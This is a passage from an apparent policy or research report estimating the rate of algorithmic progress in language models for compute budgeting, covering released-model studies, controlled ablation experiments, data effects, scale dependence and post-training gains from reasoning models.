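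The fixed-level method avoids the exponential, but a single model can distort its estimate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. A line through those two points implies progress by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, per year. Nobody made fivefold algorithmic progress in that month. xAI had used a lot of computation to reach that level, and OpenAI reached it more efficiently with methods it may have had for some time.

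The choice of performance threshold also affects the estimate. For image classifiers, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* showed that this method's results could vary about tenfold with the benchmark and the threshold. Early models can reach an easy threshold just by using more computation, so algorithms appear to matter little. They might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard threshold, so the method attributes nearly all the progress to algorithms.

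Benchmark scores can also rise because developers train for the test, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with benchmarks on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the published ones, a difference that could be due to chance and is small compared with the frontier's growth of 0.55 units a year. Training for the test probably explains little of the difference between 3x and 16x.

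Distillation is harder to rule out. Researchers usually count only the computation for the small model and leave out the large one that taught it, so a distilled model looks much more efficient than it is. Synthetic training data has the same effect when a larger model generated it, as is often the case. Scher's rates include these gains, while the Rosetta Stone paper's main result is meant to exclude them. When Ho, Denain and colleagues put distilled models back in, their estimate only changed from 6x to 5x. This suggests that distillation does not explain the gap between the studies, but the test is weak because developers often do not say whether they distilled a model, and many recent models not labelled as distilled have probably learned from synthetic data.

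The most damaging objection is to the 2024 baseline's assumption that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that developers choose how much data and computation to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. The equation underestimates progress if developers with better algorithms also train on more data, because it attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data, and overestimates progress if they use their advantage to train on less. Whitfill simulated a true improvement in data efficiency of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was -0.5.

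Some evidence suggests that the baseline is too high. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated β, the exponent that governs how fast loss falls as data grows, at about 0.04. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, β is about 0.37. The rate of progress equals the yearly improvement divided by β, so using the experimental value would make the rate about nine times smaller.

This ninefold correction applies to the logarithm of the annual rate, so dividing 3x by nine would be wrong. If the correction held for the whole estimate, the halving time would rise from eight months to six years and the annual rate would fall from about 3x to 1.1x, which for a budget is close to no algorithmic progress.

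I would be wrong to take 1.1x as the corrected figure, some might say, but Whitfill does not offer it as one.

The note calls the ninefold figure a first-pass argument and analyzes only data efficiency. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the scale of the models in their dataset. Direct comparisons also make 1.1x hard to believe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training computation as GPT-3 in 2020 but does substantially better on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Epoch AI estimates from this comparison that algorithmic progress was 2x to 5x a year.

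Mertens and colleagues allowed algorithmic efficiency to differ between developers and found large differences. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its computation and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Including a term for each developer therefore removes only part of the bias, since a company can still choose a model's size according to how well its latest methods work. Whitfill's preferred remedy is to run experiments that vary computation and algorithms separately. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* takes that approach and reports far slower progress for small models.

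Several studies roughly agree on 3x to 6x, but their agreement is also weaker support than it looks because they share inputs. The Rosetta Stone paper, Whitfill and colleagues and Scher all rely on Epoch AI's estimates of training computation, and the first two take slopes from Llama 3.1. An error in a shared input would affect every study that uses it.

### Following others and getting there first

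Scher's figures are catch-up rates, because the fixed-level method measures progress only after somebody has first reached a level of capability. The frontier rate is the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a level for the first time. To measure it directly, a company would have to train a leading model with last year's methods and see how much more computation it took. Companies have little reason to spend money on that, so researchers infer the frontier rate from equations.

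Mertens and colleagues give the clearest evidence that the two rates differ. Among models from major developers, the smallest to score 15% on MMLU-Pro needed a fiftieth of the training computation of the first to do so. When small developers are included, the reduction was about 8,000-fold. The best score rose from 30% to 85% between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, while training computation rose nearly 5,000-fold. By their accounting, the extra computation explains more than the entire improvement, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model.

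That comparison probably understates algorithmic progress at the frontier today. It depends on the doubtful figure for GPT-4.5, and it leaves out reasoning models, which are post-trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In February 2026, Epoch AI noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation.

The rate to use in a budget depends on this distinction. Suppose a leading company reaches some capability with 10^28 FLOP, and a government wants to match it two years later. At Scher's median of 16x a year, the government needs about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. At 3x a year it needs 1.1 × 10^27, or 28 times as much. The faster rate is a reasonable assumption for a program that aims only to follow the leaders, provided that it can learn from their published methods or their models' output. Its completion date then depends on when the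 leaders reach the capability.

A program that must be the first to reach AGI needs to use a frontier rate. If it assumed 16x a year when the true rate was 3x, after two years it would buy only one twenty-eighth of the computation it needed. A program aiming for parity is in nearly the same position, because it has to match levels that the leaders have only just reached.

### What two insiders think

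In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, lead author of both the 2024 baseline and the Rosetta Stone paper, gave a personal estimate of around 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The estimate covers all training computation, including post-training, so it should be higher than a rate for pretraining alone. It is an expert's reading of the studies in the table, not a separate measurement. Ho warned that the numbers might come out differently on another day.

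The same essay gives a reason to doubt that progress averages 10x a year over the long run. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, and at 10x a year algorithms would have become about a million times more efficient in that time. The two designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better training data, and some from methods that help more at larger scale, but is not sure that these add up to a millionfold improvement.

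Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year". Amodei can see private results that outside researchers cannot, so his guess is worth something, but he gave no data or interval. He started from the 1.68x a year that his former team found in a 2020 paper. He thought progress had sped up since then, and added that the older figure did not take "efficiency and hardware into account".

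That remark makes it unclear what the 4x covers. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suspects that some gains are counted twice, as both algorithmic progress and added computation. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger cluster runs at 40% of peak speed, down from 60% on the old one, until engineers restore it to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but an outsider who counts the operations performed would already include it as more computation. If Amodei's 4x includes ordinary hardware progress of 1.3x to 1.5x a year, only about 2.7x to 3.1x is left for algorithms, and a budget with a separate hardware rate should use the smaller figure. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, says he is still confused about what Amodei meant.

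Byrnes also compares training costs. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. Seven years later nanochat, a small open project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 is about 1.9x a year, which includes gains from better data and better use of the chips. This is a catch-up rate for one small model, but it is far below Scher's 16x, so even a program that only follows others cannot count on that rate at every level of capability.

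Researchers who need a single number still choose very different ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled one estimate of inference efficiency with three of training efficiency and settled on about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. This figure can't directly replace a training rate, because Tadepalli was studying whether AI research could accelerate itself, and inference efficiency matters most for that question. Published sources disagreed more about the rate of efficiency progress than about any of the analysis's other five inputs, with estimates differing by a factor of about ten.

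## Pretraining rates measured in controlled experiments

In a controlled experiment, researchers train the models themselves, changing one method at a time and measuring how much more or less computation the model needs to reach the same result. This avoids the selection bias that Whitfill found in studies of released models. But academic groups can afford to train only tiny models, and an innovation may save much more or much less computation in a run a billion times larger. So far the experiments imply annual rates of about 1.3x to 2.2x, lower than nearly all the central estimates from released models.

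### Most innovations save little computation

Hans Gundlach and a group based mainly at MIT ran the most detailed experiments, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, a figure taken from the 2024 baseline study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They started with ablations, in which they put one older component back into a modern model and measured how much efficiency it lost. Their test model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

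No single component was worth even a factor of two:

- Normalizing the numbers inside the network before each layer's main operation, instead of after it, gave 1.87x.
- AdamW, now the usual rule for adjusting parameters during training, gave 1.87x over an older rule (1.67x in a revised appendix).
- Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent the order of words, gave 1.44x.
- SwiGLU, a newer formula for the network's artificial neurons, gave 1.17x.
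- Newer schedules for the size of each training step gave less than 1.05x.

The gains were smaller still in combination. When the group put four older components back at once, the modern model was 1.33 times as efficient as the old one, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 3.43 times. The group attributes this to the old components suiting one another. In their account, putting just one of them into a modern model breaks that fit, which exaggerates the gain from its replacement.

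The group also noticed that papers introducing an innovation tend to report larger gains from it than later papers that test it alongside other innovations. A planner who collects published improvements and multiplies them will therefore overestimate progress at both steps.

### Gains that grow with scale

The computation saved by switching to the Transformer grew with the size of the training run. Before 2017 the standard design for language was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Gundlach's group trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, with the largest Transformer at 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computation to match a Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one of the same design trained with 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

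The reason is that the two designs improve at different speeds as computation grows. The group fitted this equation to each:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is training computation, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the computation the LSTM needs to match the Transformer grows as the Transformer's computation to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in computation. The Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the group treats the gain from later component changes as roughly the same at every scale.

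The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided computation between parameters and data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional computation on larger models. With ten times the computation, their formula gives 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. By the MIT group's calculation, the two recipes perform about equally at 10^20 FLOP, but the Chinchilla recipe is nearly ten times as efficient at 2 × 10^23. Few developers would have noticed the mistake before runs became large, because it wasted little computation in smaller runs.

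The group then added estimates from other papers for innovations it could not test, chiefly mixture-of-experts, which splits a model into many sub-networks and uses only a few for each word. The total gain since 2012 was about 20x at 10^16 FLOP, or 1.3x a year. Extrapolating to the largest typical runs of 2023 gave 6,930x, or 2.2x a year, which revised fits lower to 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. In both versions, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for nearly 90% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

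The paper leaves more progress unexplained than its headline comparison suggests, because the total it set out to explain is lower than its baseline implies. It presents 6,930x as most of a 22,000x gain, which leaves a gap of only about 3x. But a 22,000x gain over eleven years is 2.5x a year, and the baseline's own rate of 2.8x a year would give about 93,000x. The gap is then 13x, or nearly 30x with the revised fits. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and many small innovations could explain it, but so could an error in the baseline.

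The pattern does fit the regression by Mertens and colleagues, where the major developers' algorithmic gains were concentrated in their larger runs.

### Progress compared with what?

If an innovation improves efficiency more at larger scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method the researcher compares against. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, increasing only the computation. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays constant, because the paper assumes that mixture-of-experts doubles efficiency at any scale.

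A rate measured since 2012 is a poor guide for a program starting now, because much of it comes from the Transformer's growing advantage over a design that no leading developer uses. The program's cost estimates already assume a Transformer, so it benefits from further progress only if somebody improves on today's methods. The ablation results suggest that such improvements have been modest. For 2019 to 2023, after the Transformer had arrived, the MIT group's results imply a total gain of 2.85x at small scale, or 1.3x a year.

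Scale dependence mainly inflates estimates made by fitting one equation to many models, because the equation treats a year of research as improving efficiency by the same factor in small and large runs. It is a poor explanation for the fastest catch-up rates, such as Scher's median of 16x. Those rates measure the decline in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Without innovation, that requirement would stay the same however large the leaders' runs became. Distillation and better data are more likely causes.

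### Better data or better models?

The MIT group ran no experiments on data, because losses on different collections of text are hard to compare. Two later works address data more directly.

The first uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest begun in 2024 in which contestants try to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The main track allows about 124 million active parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and everyone trains on the same collection of web text. Each record comes with its code and training curves, so outsiders can check what changed. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates the total saving in computation at roughly 30x, or 1.61x a year.

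That rate depends on the choice of dates. Contestants achieved the 30x in about two years, but they began from a GPT-2-style recipe, so Gundlach spread the gain over the seven years since GPT-2. This is reasonable if contestants mostly collected improvements the field had made over those seven years, but it would understate the current pace if they invented much of the 30x themselves.

The result is close to the 1.58x a year that Gundlach derives from the MIT experiments at 10^18 FLOP, though he finds the match suspicious. But from 2019 to 2023, the years both sources cover, the speedrun rate implies a gain of 6.8x, against 2.85x in the experiments. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks do not carry over to larger models and that contestants have tuned their methods to the contest, but he also thinks the MIT experiments probably missed some innovations.

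To estimate the gain from data, Gundlach used Andrej Karpathy's replications of GPT-2. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning with less than a tenth of the training text, using a newer collection of educational web pages. Multiplying the speedrun total by ten for data raises it to about 300x, or 2.2x a year. Gundlach doubts that the newer text is ten times better, because OpenAI went through a small dataset many times and probably trained the small model on more text than was efficient. He guesses that quality alone accounts for 2x to 4x and that the rest comes from better use of data.

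A more direct test, published in September 2026, crossed model recipes with text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model, and the collections from a set of pages linked on Reddit to a heavily filtered crawl of the web. The experimenters trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Newer data cut the computation needed by 12.0x and newer recipes cut it by 3.7x. Multiplied together, these give 44x over six years:

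(12.0 × 3.7)^(1/6) ≈ 1.9x a year

Measured separately, the rates are about 1.5x a year for data and 1.24x for recipes, but a direct comparison of the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the whole period. Multiplying the separate rates overstates the combined gain, as it did in the MIT ablations. The 1.57x figure is better for a budget because a real program would adopt both kinds of improvement at once.

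The split between data and recipes depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a deliberately varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than the older Reddit-linked pages, probably because the benchmarks are questions in ordinary English. The order might well have reversed on a test of programming or medical knowledge. The experiment also covers only public data, most of it from the same web crawl. Leading companies pay experts to write training material and generate much more with their own models, and these rates include neither source. On the other hand, the stock of web text to filter is finite, so a ten-year program should not assume that gains from filtering will continue at 1.5x a year.

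The experiments at small and extrapolated scales compare as follows. Annual rates are the total gain spread evenly over the period.

| What changed | Training computation | Period | Total gain | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern Transformer, with other innovations | 10^16 FLOP | 2012–2023 | About 20x | 1.3x |
| Same | 10^18 FLOP | 2012–2023 | 155x | 1.6x |
| Same, extrapolated | Typical large runs of 2023 | 2012–2023 | 3,360x (revised) to 6,930x | 2.1x–2.2x |
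| Speedrun methods, data and model size fixed | Around 10^18 FLOP | 2019–2026 | About 30x | 1.6x |
| Speedrun methods, with an allowance for data | Around 10^18 FLOP | 2019–2026 | About 300x | 2.2x |
| Model recipe only | 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | 3.7x | 1.24x |
| Data only | 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | 12.0x | 1.5x |
| Recipe and data, measured together | Up to 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | About 15x | 1.57x |

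Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which sorts the known improvements into five groups. In his view, changes to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have produced less than a 10x improvement since 2018, or about 30% a year. A second group lets models handle long documents, which he considers important but cannot quantify. The third is engineering for particular chips, which can save a lot at first but soon reaches a ceiling because no program can use more than 100% of a chip. The fourth is better data, and the fifth contains changes such as reinforcement learning and tool use, which he thinks efficiency figures do not capture.

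Byrnes then tested this against nanochat's hundredfold saving over GPT-2, which excludes the effect of cheaper hardware. He suggested that learning methods contributed 5x, engineering 2.5x and data 8x. These guesses are plausible, but he chose them to fit the total. They also don't independently support the MIT paper's results, because he relied heavily on that paper for his estimate of learning methods.

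The evidence for a ceiling on engineering gains is stronger. A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed the share of peak speed that large training runs achieved between 2019 and 2025, and it stayed between 30% and 55%. Gundlach found that savings from sources other than fewer operations came to only 1.1x over the whole speedrun. A budget that counts FLOP therefore misses little of the direct savings from engineering. It may still miss the engineering work that makes large runs possible, such as preventing repeated training failures on a cluster of 100,000 chips.

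### How far small experiments can be trusted

The MIT group's final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Their scaling runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17. The group extended the fitted lines to about 10^23 FLOP, roughly five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Epoch AI's Anson Ho calls this extrapolation heroic and points out that the scale dependence might itself change at larger scales.

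A small error in slope changes the total a great deal over that distance. In the revised analysis, changing the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25% in either direction moves the 2023 total from 3,360x to as low as 485x or as high as 35,860x, assuming the lines are right at 10^16 FLOP and pivot there. The same error affects the annual rate much less, giving a range of 1.8x to 2.6x a year over the eleven years.

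Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning LSTMs for modern datasets than into tuning Transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap between them or even change its slope. The paper's frontier for 2025, 2 × 10^23 FLOP, follows a long-run trend among notable models, but Grok 4 used about 2,500 times as much compute. An AGI program would be working at least three orders of magnitude beyond even the extrapolated results.

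Critics also say that the group tested too few innovations. The same commenter counted more than 40 in the field, while the ablations covered six, and estimated that one of the omissions, an optimizer called Muon, gives a gain of about 2x by itself. A member of the MIT group replied that the paper covers progress only up to the middle of 2023 because the baseline the group was trying to explain covers the same period. That answers the criticism but makes the paper less useful for a late-2020s budget.

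Mixture-of-experts is probably the most important case. The MIT group credited it with a 2x gain at every scale, relying on other papers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later papers that found larger gains, which grew with computation. One estimated 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20x at 10^20. These estimates do not lie on one curve, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both suggest that 2x is too low for a large run. An earlier experiment, Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, also did not test a full mixture-of-experts model, for lack of computation, though it did test multi-headed attention, one of the Transformer's main components.

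Other errors can overstate the gains at frontier scale, because some methods look good only in small models. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of its innovations are unlikely to scale. Gains in the contest are also slightly larger for the smaller models. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has described the same problem at OpenAI. Data filtering may be another example. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, but a large one may do better with more text, even if its average quality is lower. Forethought cites a paper arguing that, with enough computation, it is best not to filter at all. If that is right, the 12.0x gain from data would be smaller in a frontier run.

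None of these experiments includes post-training, and the MIT paper covers a period before reasoning models existed. A planner who used 1.6x as the rate for all algorithmic progress would therefore leave out the methods that have improved models most since 2024.

### A smaller run also gets less algorithmic progress

Effective compute is easy to calculate if the efficiency factor doesn't depend on how much computation a program buys, but the factor does depend on that amount if the most valuable innovations are scale-dependent.

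Suppose someone finds a method during the program whose advantage over today's grows with scale as fast as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, and that it multiplies effective compute by 10 at 10^28 FLOP. A program that can afford a run of that size gets 10^29 FLOP of effective compute. A program with a tenth of the money trains with 10^27 FLOP, where the method multiplies effective compute by only about 4, and gets 4 × 10^27. The tenfold budget cut reduces effective compute by a factor of about 24. These numbers are hypothetical, but with any method that works better at scale, effective compute falls by a larger factor than the budget. A program with the leaders' algorithms but fewer chips therefore has a harder time matching them, because it gains less from the same algorithms.

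Forethought used the MIT results to estimate how much slower progress would have been without larger training runs. Efficiency rose 21,400x between 2017 and 2025 as runs grew, but would have risen 155x if they had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. That is 1.9x a year instead of about 3.5x, so the compute needed for the same performance would have halved about every 13 months instead of every seven. Gundlach gets 1.6x a year from the same 155x because he counts from 2012, when the LSTM design used for comparison was already available. Nearly all of the 155x comes from the switch to the Transformer, so the rate would be even lower in a period without a comparable invention.

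A fixed-target program needs a smaller final run the longer it waits, but gains that appear only because other developers are training larger models don't reduce the cost of its target. The relevant rate for this program is therefore one measured at constant capability. A rate taken from a decade of rapidly growing runs will overstate how much the program saves by waiting.

Computation may also affect which methods a program discovers. Researchers take a new design seriously only once it beats a carefully tuned older one, and if its advantage grows with scale, that advantage is easier to spot in a large experiment. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. A program that saves money by keeping its experiments small may therefore miss the improvements its budget depends on. Past rates of progress are also a weaker guide to future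 ones, because larger runs could reveal methods that nobody has been able to test. Progress at constant computation might be faster at 10^28 FLOP than it was at 10^18.

### Measuring progress every few months

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks that scale dependence distorts the figures companies calculate for themselves much less. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), he discusses whether automated research could speed itself up without more chips, but his point about measurement also applies to budgets. A company probably compares its new model with its own methods from a few months or a year earlier. Computation grows only a few times over that period, and the older methods are not LSTMs.

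Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a second model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It calculates that its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so it reports a gain of 3.3x. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant computation is 2.5x.

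The correction in this example is far smaller than the difference between 21,400x and 155x, but it would still matter in a long program. If the same error recurred every year, it would grow to about fourfold after five years. Davidson is also guessing at how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the figures that would settle the question. His argument is a good reason to trust a company's recent internal rate, if a government can get one, more than a public estimate that starts in 2012, but it doesn't make the public estimates more reliable.

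A government program could run the constant-computation test on its own methods by repeating a 10^25 FLOP training run each year with the latest algorithms. Each run would cost roughly $11 million to $21 million at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. This would measure the rate of algorithmic progress much closer to the scale at which the program intends to spend.

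## Gains from post-training and reasoning

Pretraining loss does not reflect anything developers do to a model after pretraining, which can matter a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, yet o3 is far more capable. The comparison became possible in late 2026, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's losses and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives these figures:

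| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 update | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within a company. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured its losses on unseen code from its own codebase. The scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's public version, o1's score is almost the same, at 142.7, and o3's is slightly lower than in Anthropic's, at 147.1.

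*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's advantage to reinforcement learning. Reasoning training combines reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on worked solutions.

The near-equal losses suggest that o3 started from GPT-4o or something close to it, though it may have started from GPT-4.1 instead. Epoch AI also sees some chance that o3 was trained partly on GPT-4.5's output. If so, some of the 22-point gain depended on GPT-4.5's large pretraining run, which a comparison of GPT-4o with o3 leaves out.

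### What a pretraining budget would have missed

o3 gained 22 ECI points over GPT-4o with almost no reduction in pretraining loss, while GPT-4.5 gained 10 with a clearly lower loss. A planner who forecast capability from pretraining loss alone would have expected o3 to be no better than GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 to be better than both. According to Epoch AI, frontier models without reasoning training have gained about 6 ECI points a year, so a 22-point gain would have taken them more than three and a half years. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, less than a year after the first GPT-4o.

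Such a planner would have bought too many chips for pretraining, because part of the progress to o3's level did not need a larger pretraining run. The planner would also have budgeted nothing for reinforcement learning, the tasks that the model practises on, or the longer answers that reasoning models write. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

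### Converting a gain into pretraining computation

To put post-training in the same budget as pretraining, researchers ask how much more pretraining would have produced the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the answer the compute-equivalent gain and define it in four steps:

1. Train a model efficiently with computation C and measure its performance.
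2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same C, plus the post-training technique.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that a model without the technique would need to match the improved performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger one without it. For example, Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. It beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10^23, on several benchmarks, so the gain there was equivalent to more than 20x as much training compute. On translation, the gain was only about 1x, even though Toolformer had a translation tool.

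Some of the other results are below, with the one-time computation given as a share of the original training computation and the running cost as a multiple of the model's previous running cost.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | About 9x on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10x |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10x on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | 1x |
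| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | Over 26x on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200x |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned technical text | About 5x in science and engineering; over 67x in mathematics | 10% | 1x |
| The same, with a majority vote among many answers | Over 6x; over 2,000x | 10% | Over 16x; over 64x |
| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900x at following instructions; none on many other benchmarks | 0.3% | 1x |

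Epoch AI's summary of the survey says that a single technique usually gives a gain of 5x to 30x, the same range that Aschenbrenner cited for "unhobbling". These figures now mostly describe past gains. Developers have long since built step-by-step reasoning, instruction following and tool use into their standard models, so a program that starts from a current model already has those gains.

The largest numbers are also hard to interpret as equivalent amounts of computation. Nobody would pretrain a model with 3,900 times as much computation to make it follow instructions, and there would not be enough text to do it. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for some techniques because the unaided model could not do the task. Byrnes goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and puts reinforcement learning among the changes that efficiency figures cannot really measure. That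 seems too strong where a larger model without the technique reaches the same score, because the two training costs can then be compared directly, but it is a fair objection to any conversion that extrapolates far beyond existing models.

### About 10x from the first reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) applies the same idea to o1 and its successors. The study fits an S-shaped curve relating pretraining computation to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. It uses the curve to estimate how much pretraining computation GPT-4o would have needed to match a reasoning model's score, then divides that amount by what GPT-4o actually used.

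Suppose, for illustration, that ten times the computation triples a model's odds of answering a question correctly. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1. Tripling them gives 3 to 1, or 75%, so reasoning training that raises the score from 50% to 75% has a compute-equivalent gain of 10x. A rise from 75% to 90% is also a 10x gain, although it adds fewer points. If ten times the computation only doubled the odds, the first rise would be a 38x gain. As in the studies of released models, the estimated gain depends heavily on the slope of the curve relating performance to computation.

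The gain from GPT-4o to o1 at its highest reasoning setting was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The study repeated the calculation with several OpenAI reasoning models on MATH Level 5, a set of high-school competition problems, and on a mock mathematics competition. It also compared Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The central estimate was around 10x, with individual results between 1x and 100x.

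The true gain on these benchmarks could be larger, because the curve attributes to computation some gains that came from better pretraining algorithms, as some of the Rosetta Stone estimates did. This makes the multiple of computation needed to match o1 look smaller than it is. But some tasks hardly benefit, which a benchmark average can hide. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked, and little on creative writing or on guessing where a photograph was taken. Mathematics and programming improved more, probably because a computer can check the answers. An AGI program needs both kinds of work, so 10x is too high as an average over everything people do.

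Part of the 10x also comes from thinking for longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. The two contributed about equally, or about 3.2x each, since the gains multiply. Training may have contributed less, because even without extended thinking Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor. A program limited to short answers should therefore expect a gain of about 3x or less from post-training.

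### No reliable annual rate

The only published annual rate for post-training is 3x, and it has almost nothing behind it. It comes from a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes. The footnote multiplies three annual factors for 2018 to 2024:

4.2 (training computation) × 2.8 (algorithms) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35x a year

The first two factors have references, but Anthropic calls the third an "informal estimate". Its purpose was to help define a warning threshold of two average years of AI progress within one year. A rough figure may be good enough for that, but it's a poor basis for a government's spending plan. Its similarity to the usual 3x for pretraining isn't evidence for either figure.

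Better data would require a series of models with known post-training computation, and companies publish too little for Epoch AI to work out a trend. A planner also can't get the post-training rate by dividing the Rosetta Stone paper's 6x for finished models by the baseline's 2.8x for pretraining. The result is about 2.1x, but both figures are so uncertain that the true ratio could be below 1x or above 30x.

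Some newer evidence suggests that post-training keeps improving. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the perplexity of each model's pretrained base, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss, then fitted an equation that predicts the finished model's ECI score from that loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The frontier of open-weight models rose 13.3 points a year, so about half the improvement came from outside pretraining. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code.

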